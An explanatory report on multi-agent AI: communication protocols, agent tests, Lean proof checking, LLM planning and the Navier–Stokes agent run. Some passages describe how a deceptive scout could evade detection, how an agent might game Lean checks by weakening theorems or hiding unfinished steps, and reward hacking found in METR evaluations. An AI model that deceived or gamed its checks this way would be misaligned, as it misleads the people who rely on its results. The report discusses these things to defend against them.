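Agents also need to know what tools are available and what other agents can do. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools and data (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*). If the company's security-review system supports MCP, it can give the billing agent's harness a list of its tools, with a description of each and the inputs it needs. The agent can then find the tool for requesting a review without a developer writing a custom connection.

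A July 2026 update made the core of MCP stateless, so a server can handle each request without remembering earlier ones. This makes it easier to spread requests over many servers. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, although this presumably includes many automatic and repeated downloads.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, does a similar job for agents. As the Agentic AI Foundation describes it, an agent publishes an agent card, a structured description of what it can do and how to contact it. Another company's agent can read the card and delegate a task without a person arranging it. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) dates the first stable version to 12 March 2026 and reports that the project joined MCP at the foundation on 17 August. *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands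 in Major Cloud Platforms* (Linux Foundation, 2026) counts the organisations that support the standard, but doesn't show how much they use it.

Sifakis objects that such protocols only provide channels. They don't determine what agents should tell each other or ensure that the messages are reliable, and KQML and FIPA had the same problem. An agent card may describe a poor security reviewer as an excellent one. A digital signature on the card can prove who published it, but not that the description is accurate.

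### One scout is lying

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of whether agents can identify an unreliable source. A listener agent makes ten to fifteen decisions about a world it can't observe, such as which of two routes to take. It relies on reports from four scouts, each covering part of the world. One scout gives false reports at a fixed rate, and nobody warns the listener that this might happen.

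The reports overlap, so the listener can catch the liar by comparing them. If one scout says a road is fast and two others say it is slow, the listener should trust the first scout less from then on. Anthropic compared the models with a simple policy of averaging all the reports, and with one that ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

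Newer models generally did better in all the scenarios. But the scouts were scripts, and the liar never changed its behaviour to avoid detection. A real deceiver could tell the truth until an important decision came up, or get a second source to support the lie.

### The deciding fact is private

In Anthropic's other test, by contrast, the agents are honest but the important facts are scattered among them. Four agents discuss two options, such as two job candidates, and then vote. The evidence they all share favours the wrong candidate, while each fact that favours the right one is known to only one agent.

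Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups of other models chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. A coin toss would have been right half the time, so most groups did worse by discussing than they would have by guessing. The agents could evaluate the evidence but failed to pool it. An agent may not mention its private fact, or may mention it and then give way when the other three disagree.

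Making agents more sceptical would help with the lying scout but make this problem worse, since a lone agent with a decisive fact looks much like one with a false fact. Anthropic argues that agents need something like the reputations, courts and peer review that people use to decide whom to believe. When all the facts fit in one context window, a simpler solution is to collect them before any discussion and give them to a single agent. The separate replies in Salemi and colleagues' blackboard already work somewhat like this, although a helper still has to recognise that its information is relevant.

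### Does knowledge need a formal structure?

Sifakis argued in September 2026 that autonomous agents have to keep a large body of knowledge consistent and derive new facts from it, and that current learned systems can't do this by themselves. This might matter if the company changes the review rule to cover only files that store card numbers, and refunds.py passes them on without storing them. If an agent updates one note but misses two others, a search may return either version of the rule. In an ontology, a program can detect the contradiction if the old rule implies that refunds.py needs a review and the new one implies that it doesn't.

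However, agents that keep their knowledge in ordinary text have done much useful work. Google's migration agents, for example, relied on text playbooks, plans and debugging notes. A language model can also combine the card-number fact with the review rule when it reads both, without anyone translating them into logic. Text is quick to write and can include reasons and exceptions that are difficult to formalise, which avoids much of the knowledge-acquisition problem of the 1980s. The poor results for structured memory in *MemoryArena* also support keeping knowledge in text.

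Formally structured knowledge still requires a language model to translate the agent's question into a query. If the translation is wrong, the answer will be wrong even when the database is perfectly consistent. Sifakis reports that models generally translate ordinary questions into database queries with less than 90% accuracy, and these errors compound over a series of queries.

The best direct evidence on consistency comes from the questions about changed facts in Huang and colleagues' comparison. Graphs did best on two of the three models, scoring 55 and 44 out of 100, compared with 46 and 27 for vector search. On the third model, no method scored above 32 when the history was about 6,000 tokens long. At 262,000 tokens, the graph reached 47 and a method that groups past experience into reusable skills reached 51, while vector search gained less. Structure helped somewhat, but no method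 was reliable. These were small open models, and stronger ones may be better at noticing which of two notes is out of date.

The effort worth putting into structuring a note probably depends on what happens when the note is wrong or overlooked. An incorrect note about a date library will soon cause a failed test, so ordinary text is usually good enough. But if an agent overlooks the review rule, refunds.py will still compile and pass every test, so the company has a good reason to store that rule in a form that a program can apply to every file.

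## What does logical reasoning add to learned agents?

A language model can read the review rule and write out, step by step, why refunds.py needs a security review. It can handle rules and exceptions in ordinary English, but any of its steps may be wrong. A reasoning program can derive the same conclusion from the two lines of logic in the ontology. It makes only valid steps, but it can use only what somebody has stated formally. In many agents, a language model now proposes an answer and a reasoning program checks it.

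### Reasoning written in sentences

Most current language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This lets the model use more computation on harder problems and build on its earlier results. But training often rewards only the final answer, so it doesn't directly encourage valid steps.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, measured how often a correct answer comes with invalid steps. They trained small language models on artificial word problems for which a program can check every step. In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (parts of the gut). To count a manatee's organs, the model should add the glands to the ilea. If it adds the number of manatees to the ilea instead, it gets the same total, but the step is invalid because it counts manatees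 as organs.

On problems as long as those in its training, the model's correct answers nearly always had valid steps. The hardest test problems needed 23 operations, while training problems needed at most 15. The model answered 58% of the hardest problems correctly, but 31.6% of those correct answers had invalid steps. Over half of the invalid solutions passed every check on form and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities, so a person skimming them could easily miss the error.

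These models had 124 million parameters, far fewer than the models that run agents, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones. An invalid written step also doesn't prove the model's internal computation was wrong. But the result means people can't take a correct answer as evidence that the written reasoning is valid.

### What formal programs guarantee

In formal inference, every step follows a fixed rule, so the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Logicians call this property soundness. Three kinds of program can provide it for agents:

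- A planner searches for a series of actions that leads from the current state to a goal, using preconditions and effects as STRIPS did.
- A constraint solver searches for values that satisfy every condition in a list.
- A proof assistant, such as Lean, checks that every step of a mathematical proof follows from definitions and earlier results.

Some of these programs can also prove that a task is impossible. If three test runs each need the company's only test database for two hours, a constraint solver can prove that no schedule finishes them all in five hours. Language models have been poor at identifying such cases. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) reports a planning test that included impossible tasks, such as a delivery to a city with no truck. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller versions identified the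 task as impossible in only 8.9% of 360 attempts. None of these models was trained for long reasoning, so newer models may do much better.

The solver's proof guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the premises. If the company actually has two test databases, the proof is still valid, but its conclusion is false.

### One plan with one mistake

A generate-and-check loop pairs a language model with a formal checker. The model proposes a plan or proof, and the checker either accepts it or returns an error. The model then revises its proposal until the checker accepts it or the loop reaches a set limit. The checker can be much simpler than a planner because it only has to follow one proposed plan, not search through all the possible ones.

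Suppose the company wants to translate refunds.py, replace its date library and release it. The checker has this description of the actions:

| Action | What must be true first | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Translate | Nothing | The file is translated |
| Replace library | The file is translated | The file uses the new library and no longer counts as tested |
| Test | The file is translated | The file counts as tested |
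| Release | The file uses the new library and counts as tested | The file is live |

The model proposes to translate the file, test it, replace the library and then release the file. The checker works through the plan, updating its record after each action. It accepts the first three steps, but replacing the library invalidates the earlier test, so it returns an error at step 4, which requires a tested file. The model moves the test after the library change, and the checker accepts the new plan.

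Researchers often use a program called VAL for this. It reports the first step that fails and the preconditions that were not met. It can also report that every action was allowed but the plan never reached the goal, as would happen if the model left out the release. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) uses both kinds of error to correct the description of the actions rather than the plan. It starts with plans known to work, so if one fails under a description written by a language model, the description must be wrong.

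In the tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, 89% of the failed plans contained an action whose preconditions were not met, an error this kind of checker detects. When the models acted one step at a time, asking the same model to review each action did not improve the results. The reviewer had the same history as the agent and could not inspect the actual state, so it probably made many of the same mistakes.

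### A two-line proof

The loop works the same way in Lean. This attempt to prove that 7 is odd has one line for the statement and one for the proof:

```
theorem seven_is_odd : ∃ k : Nat, 7 = 2 * k + 1 :=
  ⟨4, by decide⟩
```

A model tries to prove in Lean that 7 = 2k + 1 for some natural number k. Its first proof uses k = 4. Lean checks the equation by calculation and returns an error because 7 = 2 × 4 + 1 is false. The model changes the 4 to a 3, and Lean accepts the proof.

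Lean accepts a completed proof only if it passes a check by the kernel, a small part of the system. An agent can therefore use any method to find a proof, including guessing, without making the result less reliable. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, an accepted proof follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms (statements accepted without proof) in the file and the libraries it uses.

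### A hundred steps in a row

Checking matters more as tasks get longer. An agent that gets each step right with probability p completes t steps without a mistake with probability p^t, hence the 37% chance of completing 100 steps at 99% each. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps H that the agent can complete with a chosen probability s:

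H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, this gives 69 steps.

Now suppose a checker catches 90% of wrong steps, never rejects a right one, and makes the agent try again after each rejection. Out of 1,000 attempts at a step, 990 are right and 10 are wrong. The checker stops nine of the wrong ones, so 991 attempts pass, and 990 of those, or about 99.9%, are right.

| Checker | Accepted steps that are right | Success over 100 steps | Steps completed with 50% probability |
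|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 37% | 69 |
| Catches 90% of mistakes | 99.9% | 90% | About 690 |
| Catches 99% of mistakes | 99.99% | 99% | About 6,900 |

These figures assume that every step has the same chance of success, whatever happened before it, and that a retry has the same chance as the first attempt. Sinha and colleagues found that the first assumption can fail for real models. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and had them add one word's number to a running total each turn. The models had all the knowledge they needed and no planning to do. Qwen3-32B almost always got the first turn right, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in over half of its attempts.

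The decline came partly from the growing history and partly from the mistakes in it. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into earlier turns, the models made more mistakes in later ones, except for those that reasoned before answering. For the affected models, a checker could help more than the table indicates by keeping wrong steps out of the history, as long as the harness also removes the rejected attempts.

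Retries can also help less than the table suggests. Suppose 1% of steps are beyond the model, however often it tries. If a checker rejects every attempt at 90% of these steps, the agent still completes 100 steps correctly only 37% of the time. It finishes with an undetected mistake in about 4% of runs and gets stuck in nearly 60%. The checker detects most of the failed runs but doesn't make the agent more capable.

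*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful but unconfirmed starting assumption. The evidence it reviews suggests that long runs tend either to go well or to go badly off course, and researchers can't yet predict which. The table is therefore more useful for showing why checks matter than for predicting how a particular agent will perform.

### Can language models plan?

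*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that large language models can't plan on their own. It distinguishes knowing about actions from assembling them into a plan that works. A model can state that a wedding needs a venue and a caterer and still produce a plan in which two steps conflict. The paper also argues that a model that takes the same time to produce every token can't be reasoning in a principled way, since some problems take far longer to solve than others.

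Their main evidence was that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked. The models did much worse when actions and objects were renamed, which makes no difference to an ordinary planner. Without an example to follow, Claude 3 Opus solved 59% of block-stacking problems, but none of them when the names were misleading. This suggested that the models were recalling plans similar to ones they had seen. They were also poor at checking their own work. On a graph-colouring problem, GPT-4 did worse when it criticised and revised its answers than when it answered once, because it failed to recognise correct answers.

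Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, a loop in which a language model suggests plans and external programs check them. With feedback from the plan validator VAL, the success rate on block stacking rose to 82% within 15 rounds. When the same problems used misleading names, it reached only about 10%, because a checker can't help much if the model rarely suggests anything close to a working plan.

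Newer models have overturned much of the evidence. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), whose results now include models from 2026, tests models on 360 new tasks based on an international planning competition, some involving hundreds of blocks. The models could not use tools, and the plan validator VAL checked every plan. The paper also replaces all the names in the tasks with random strings to test how much the models depended on the original names.

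| | Tasks solved | Tasks solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner tested | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes recognised a familiar puzzle despite the random names, which may have helped. But in the four types of task it never recognised, it solved nearly as many problems as it had before the names were randomised, so memory can't explain most of its success. It also wrote more reasoning when the names were random. The objection about fixed computation largely doesn't apply to models that can use more tokens on harder problems.

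The comparison with conventional planners is closer than the totals suggest. Gemini won easily on some types of task but solved only 16 of 45 planetary rover problems, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Gemini also needed far more computing power. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports a wider lead for GPT-5.2, which solved all 96 problems in two domains while conventional planners ran out of time on many of them. However, the researchers deliberately chose problems that are hard for conventional planners and allowed only five minutes for each.

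Whether a planner still helps depends on the model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) describes a system in which language-model agents write a formal description of the problem and a planner solves it. The system raised GPT-5.4's success rate to 100% on three of four sets of problems, well above its rate alone. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without it.

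The claim that language models can't plan is therefore out of date, but there is still good reason to check their plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and nothing in the model guarantees that any particular plan will work. Corrêa and colleagues used VAL to identify the valid plans.

### Using a result without trusting its author

Checked reasoning also helps when there are several agents, because an agent that receives a formal proof can run the checker itself. It doesn't need to know which agent wrote the proof, how reliable that agent is or how many others agree. This can avoid two problems seen in Anthropic's tests, where a listener had to work out which scout was lying and groups failed to use decisive facts that only one member knew.

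Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Turing Agent*, use this to divide a proof among agents:

1. One agent translates the theorem from a research paper into Lean and reviews the translation.
2. Another agent breaks the theorem into smaller claims. Before anyone works on them, it has to prove in Lean that the claims together imply the theorem.
3. Several agents prove the claims in parallel, splitting them further if necessary.
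4. The system rechecks the finished proofs and combines them, using the proof from step 2.

The orchestrators in SwarmBench were weakest at combining results, and the five translated parts of a billing program can each work separately but fail together. Here, step 2 ensures in advance that the parts will fit together. It doesn't ensure that each claim is true, so an agent may still spend hours on a claim that nobody can prove.

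Chen and colleagues used the system to finish checking three results in theoretical computer science that OpenAI's models had produced but not fully verified. One result required checking about a hundred claims. The agents also proved some claims that the final proof never used, because Lean can check whether a claim is true but not whether it is useful.

In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents share partial results through a searchable store, with no orchestrator. One agent found complete Lean proofs for 24% of the algebra problems, and sixteen agents found them for 56%. Much of this improvement came from making more attempts. Four agents solved 42% of the problems when they could read each other's messages and 38% when each could read only its own.

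The store ranks messages partly by how often other agents cite them. Without this ranking, the success rate of eight agents fell from 60% to 41% on web research but only from 49% to 42% on proofs, possibly because an agent can test a doubtful lemma (a smaller result used in a larger proof) in Lean, whereas on the web it has to rely more on what other agents found useful.

Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare a checked theorem to an off-the-shelf part that people can use without understanding how it works. Using theorems this way makes very large projects possible. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) has over 1.9 million lines, and its authors consider it neither realistic nor meaningful for people to inspect every one. They instead take responsibility for the main theorem, the definitions and the results they import. Lean's kernel checks every proof by the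 same rules, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

Accepting work from an unknown agent still takes care. Lean lets a writer mark a missing step with "sorry", and a theorem that depends on an unfinished one can still look complete in the editor. An agent that can edit files could also change the theorem to an easier one, and *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) stresses that acceptance by Lean doesn't rule this out. The Lean Language Reference therefore recommends treating unreviewed AI proofs as if their authors might be trying to cheat.

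In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom follow this advice in a test on open mathematical problems. They keep a trusted copy of each statement where the agent can't reach it. A separate program compiles the agent's proof in isolation, confirms that the statement and all its definitions match the trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. People then have to trust only the kernel, the comparison program and the isolation.

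Even proof checkers can have faults. In July 2026, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced a repair to a fault in Lean's kernel that could have let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted. An independently written second checker did not have this fault, which is a good reason to use more than one checker.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The proof that 7 is odd depends on k being a natural number. If the statement allowed fractions, Lean would also accept a proof that 8 is odd, with k = 3.5. That proof would be valid, but the statement would no longer mean "odd".

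Such mistakes are harder to see in advanced mathematics. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) considers the theorem that every continuous function on a nonempty compact set (such as the closed interval from 0 to 1) has a maximum. A translation into Lean might omit "nonempty". That version is false for the empty set, so no agent will be able to prove it. Reversing the order of "there is" and "for every" is a worse mistake, because the statement becomes "for every point, there is a point at least as high", which is trivially true since each point is as high as itself. An agent can prove this immediately, and others may then cite it as if it were the real theorem.

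Agents often make mistakes when they write formal statements. On 143 problems in theoretical computer science, nearly all of Turing Agent's statements compiled in Lean, but only about 57–62% had the intended meaning. Sharing checked results also spreads these mistakes, because an agent that doesn't have to read another agent's proof may not look closely at the statement it proves either.

Sometimes even the original wording is unclear. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős in which "density" could mean three things. An agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, while the third version is still open. Lean can't determine which meaning Erdős intended.

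Somebody therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original, and a language model can help. In Turing Agent, the agent that translates the main theorem also checks its translation against the original. It reviews only some of the smaller claims that other agents write, because reviewing all of them would cost too much. For their test, Bloom personally checked all 18 conjectures that a program had translated. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that people have to do this even for the most celebrated results, including the Navier–Stokes proof. Checking a statement and its definitions usually takes much less work than checking the proof, but it requires someone who understands the subject.

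### Tasks that are only partly formal

Most tasks have no complete formal description to check a plan against. The description of actions for refunds.py did not mention card numbers, so the checker approved a plan that releases the file without a security review. Making the review a precondition of release would fix this, but someone has to think of it first. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest having language models draft action descriptions for experts to correct. This should reduce the knowledge-acquisition problem, although experts can also overlook a missing condition.

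Mathematics has a milder version of the problem. An agent may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean because the argument depends on well-known results that nobody has yet added to Lean's library. The formal test then records a failure even though the argument is correct.

Logical rules can be useful even when they describe only part of what makes a program good. A company can't define everything that makes a billing program good, but it can require that no customer pays the same invoice twice and that someone reviews files handling card numbers before release. A checker outside the language model can apply these rules at every step. This is safer than relying on the prompt because, as *The Horizon Gap* warns, summaries of a long history can drop safety rules that haven't come up recently. The checker can't determine whether customers will understand the new invoices, so a person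 still has to read some of them.

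## What happened when 10,000 agents worked on one proof?

In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations. The run combined a trained model, findings that agents passed to each other, and a formal check in Lean. It shows how machine learning, knowledge representation and logical reasoning work together on a hard task, and how much people still decided.

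### The question and the answer

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids such as water and air. They include viscosity, a kind of friction that tends to smooth out the motion. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth can still reach unlimited speed within a finite time, an event called a singularity or blowup.

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. The official problem has four versions, A to D. Proving A or B would show that the motion always stays smooth, while proving C or D would show that it can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's agents proved C and D. In their solution, the force sets a still fluid moving and creates a vortex that spirals inward, getting thinner and faster. Its speed grows without limit,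 but its energy stays finite.

The equations can be rearranged to give the force f in terms of the fluid's velocity u and pressure p (here with the viscosity set to 1):

f = ∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p − Δu

It is easy to choose a motion that blows up and use this formula to calculate the force that would cause it. But the terms on the right become infinite, so the force normally does too. The agents had to find a motion in which these terms cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

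### From Euler to Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the run:

1. On 28 August, OpenAI began training a new internal model, significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra.
2. On 1 September, researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They started groups of agents on all the open ones, along with some easier problems. Agents could send messages within their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet.
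3. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. They proved that blowup can happen even with no outside force.
4. OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. During the effort it also switched to a further trained version of the model, and used Codex to combine the most useful insights from different groups.
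5. On 5 September, a group of about 10,000 agents reached a proof, 88 hours after the first agents had started.
6. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it.

The 88 hours include the roughly 50 hours spent on Euler, so the Navier–Stokes agents had the Euler proof for at most about the last 38.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens while solving Navier–Stokes. That averages 270 messages and about 13 million tokens for each of the 10,000 agents. The work was probably not divided equally, but OpenAI has not published the distribution.

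The Navier–Stokes agents produced about 48,000 tokens, or roughly 36,000 words, for each message they sent. This ratio doesn't depend on how they shared the work. Unless the messages were extremely long, the agents therefore did most of their work separately and communicated only occasionally. On all the other problems together, agents produced about 77,000 tokens per message, so the Navier–Stokes agents communicated more often relative to how much they wrote.

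Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison (2026) calculates in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI's own computing probably cost less. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) cite an outside guess of about $1 million in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*.

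### Who decided what

People at OpenAI decided:

- which problems to attempt, and which version to give each group
- when to move agents from one problem to another
- which earlier result to give them
- when to change the model
- when to combine the groups' insights, and to use Codex for it
- which model would write the Lean version.

The agents apparently decided:

- which mathematical approaches to try, though people encouraged the groups to try different ones
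- what to read and calculate
- what to tell each other, and which findings to build on
- how to construct the vortex and prove each step.

The agents' list is partly inferred. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) points out that OpenAI's papers describe no method. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how the 10,000 agents divided the work, whether any acted as orchestrators, or who judged the proof complete.

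The agents seem to have had a lot of autonomy in doing the mathematics but much less in running the project. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, says the team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not meaningfully contribute to the mathematics. If so, people are unlikely to have supplied the main steps of the proof.

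However, they still affected its content by giving the 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents the Euler proof, a result that might help. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the written paper acknowledges the collaboration between mathematicians and AI models.

Counting human interventions would exaggerate the group's autonomy, because a single decision could redirect thousands of agents. OpenAI describes only a handful of human decisions, compared with 2.7 million messages between agents. Some human decisions also left much of the work to a model. For example, people chose to combine the groups' insights, but Codex combined them.

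### What learning, sharing and checking contributed

The trained model must have supplied most of the new mathematics, since the people could not have done so. The Euler result suggests that the model mattered more than the size of the group, because fewer than 100 agents solved a major problem in about two days. But OpenAI has not reported giving the same task to one agent, or to 10,000 agents using an older model. It also hasn't said whether it trained the model to work in groups.

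The Navier–Stokes agents got shared knowledge from messages, the Euler proof, the combined insights and the stored copy of the internet. OpenAI confirms that the successful group received guidance based on the agents' own intermediate results. This is good evidence that the agents had useful shared knowledge, but it doesn't show that they needed it. To test that, OpenAI would have to compare them with a similar group that lacked either the Euler proof or the insights from other groups.

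OpenAI put more agents on the problem, gave them new material and replaced their model within the same few days, so nobody can tell from the published account which change made the difference. Even the effects of learning and shared knowledge are hard to separate, because an agent could have learned a published technique during pretraining or read about it during the run.

OpenAI mentions formal checking in Lean only after the agents had found the proof. They could run code, so they may have used Lean earlier, but its main role seems to have been to confirm the result. This meant that nobody had to read the millions of messages to establish that the theorem was true. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that the Lean version has about 230,000 lines.

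The check covers the Lean proof, which is not identical to the 166-page written one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the two and finds that they split up some expressions differently. At one point, the Lean version also doesn't rely on an earlier result that the written version cites. The Lean check therefore doesn't guarantee that every line of the written proof is correct, though an error there would not make the theorem false.

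It also doesn't make the proof easy to understand. In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, Brumfiel (2026) reports that mathematicians told NPR two weeks after the announcement that they had learned little from the solution so far. By November, mathematicians at Fudan University had written *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), a self-contained version based on two of OpenAI's ideas. They describe the construction as a swirling background flow that blows up, plus rapid oscillations that turn the infinite part of the force into a smooth one.

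### The idea of using a force

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years developing a way to produce blowup with an outside force, while most researchers in the field relied on computer simulations. They build the motion in layers. Tao (2026), a mathematician at UCLA, explains that each layer adds a small, rapidly varying correction. The existing flow amplifies this correction exponentially, so that the correction dominates by the time the next layer is added.

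Each layer needs only a smooth force, but infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one. A simpler example is the sum of the waves sin(4ⁿx)/2ⁿ for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each wave is half as high as the one before, so the sum is a continuous curve. But each wave is also twice as steep, and the sum is so jagged that it has no slope anywhere. By 2023, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had proved blowup for a version of the Euler equations with a rough force, but the Millennium problem required a smooth one.

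Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI and a rival team, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, both relied heavily on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Millennium problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Although the agents worked autonomously during the run, they could draw on years of published human work, including a strategy that few other mathematicians were pursuing.

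### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked together for about a year, using Claude and Codex. In mid-August they proved blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They released this result the night before OpenAI's announcement, sooner than they had planned.

Buckmaster says OpenAI started its run after hearing about their progress. The pair had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project, and Buckmaster says OpenAI didn't answer when he asked whether its model had trained on those sessions. He also alleges that Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author, and describes a remark by Bubeck about ruining his career as a threat.

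OpenAI agrees that rumours prompted the run, and that it later realised they were about Buckmaster and Alpöge. But it says that its researchers and agents did not see the pair's work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. It acknowledges that the pair were first to the forced Euler result. Bubeck says he never asked for Alpöge's name to be taken off Alpöge's own work. He says the discussion was about a possible rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and that he thought an Anthropic employee should not be credited as an author on that rewrite. He has apologised for the career remark.

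On 8 September, OpenAI said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it considered this unlikely. By late September, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira, it said an investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts. TNW suggests that publishing three things would help settle the matter: the agents' logs, details of which products the pair used, and whether OpenAI could train on that data.

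The timing supports Buckmaster's claim that news of the pair's progress led to the run, and OpenAI doesn't deny it. The evidence that their ideas reached the agents is much weaker. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes OpenAI's Navier–Stokes method as similar to theirs, but the agents could have found the general strategy in Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers. OpenAI also says it assigned all four versions of the problem, so it didn't need a tip to include the versions with a force.

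The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem "has apparently been settled", and that it would take its time over assigning credit. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. Many mathematicians cared more about the version without an outside force, which they expected to be much harder. Liu reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge proved blowup for that version too on 20 November, with extensive help from AI. Their Lean library has about 600,000 lines.

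### A mathematician guides the agents

In December 2026, Google DeepMind published a result in number theory from a team of agents guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano. Ordinary whole numbers have only one factorisation into primes, but this can fail in larger number systems. For example, if √−5 is allowed, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). The class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the average size of certain parts of this group, one for each odd prime. Mathematicians had proved the case of the prime 3 in 1971. DeepMind's agents proved that the average for 5 is 2, as predicted.

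DeepMind's system, Cogentic, has a more clearly described structure than OpenAI's group. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), explains how it works. An orchestrator sends several agents in different directions, but it is not allowed to guess the answer or favour an approach. Some reviewers examine each draft separately, while others compare drafts to find mistakes they have in common. Even when reviewers reject a draft, the system rechecks any sound lemmas in it and saves them in a shared store. It also records dead ends so that other agents can avoid them.

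The agents first improved a 26-year-old upper bound, then proved that the average was bounded. The research team encouraged them to look for the exact value, and the agents found it. Pagano understood enough of the argument to identify its main idea only after that.

Pagano turned that idea into a general method for any odd prime and gave it back to the agents. They used it to find a new proof of the 1971 theorem and to prove that the class number, the size of the class group, is divisible by 3 for a positive proportion of these number systems. A second DeepMind system, Aletheia2, used the method to improve the best known bound for the prime 7.

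In both projects, people chose the direction and agents found the proof. OpenAI's researchers mainly decided where to send agents and what to give them, whereas Pagano also contributed mathematics by generalising what the agents had found. The account doesn't show whether the agents could have done this themselves.

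## How fast is autonomy rising, and which causes matter most?

Since 2023, the length of software tasks that leading models can complete has doubled about every four months. The freedom people give agents has also grown, though less evenly. A single project like the Navier–Stokes run can't show this pace or explain why autonomy is rising.

### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

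1. Skilled contractors attempt each task as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. For tasks without reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. The agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR checks the attempts for reward hacking and corrects the scores.
4. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success for each length of task.
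5. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from eight to sixteen. One way to write it is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

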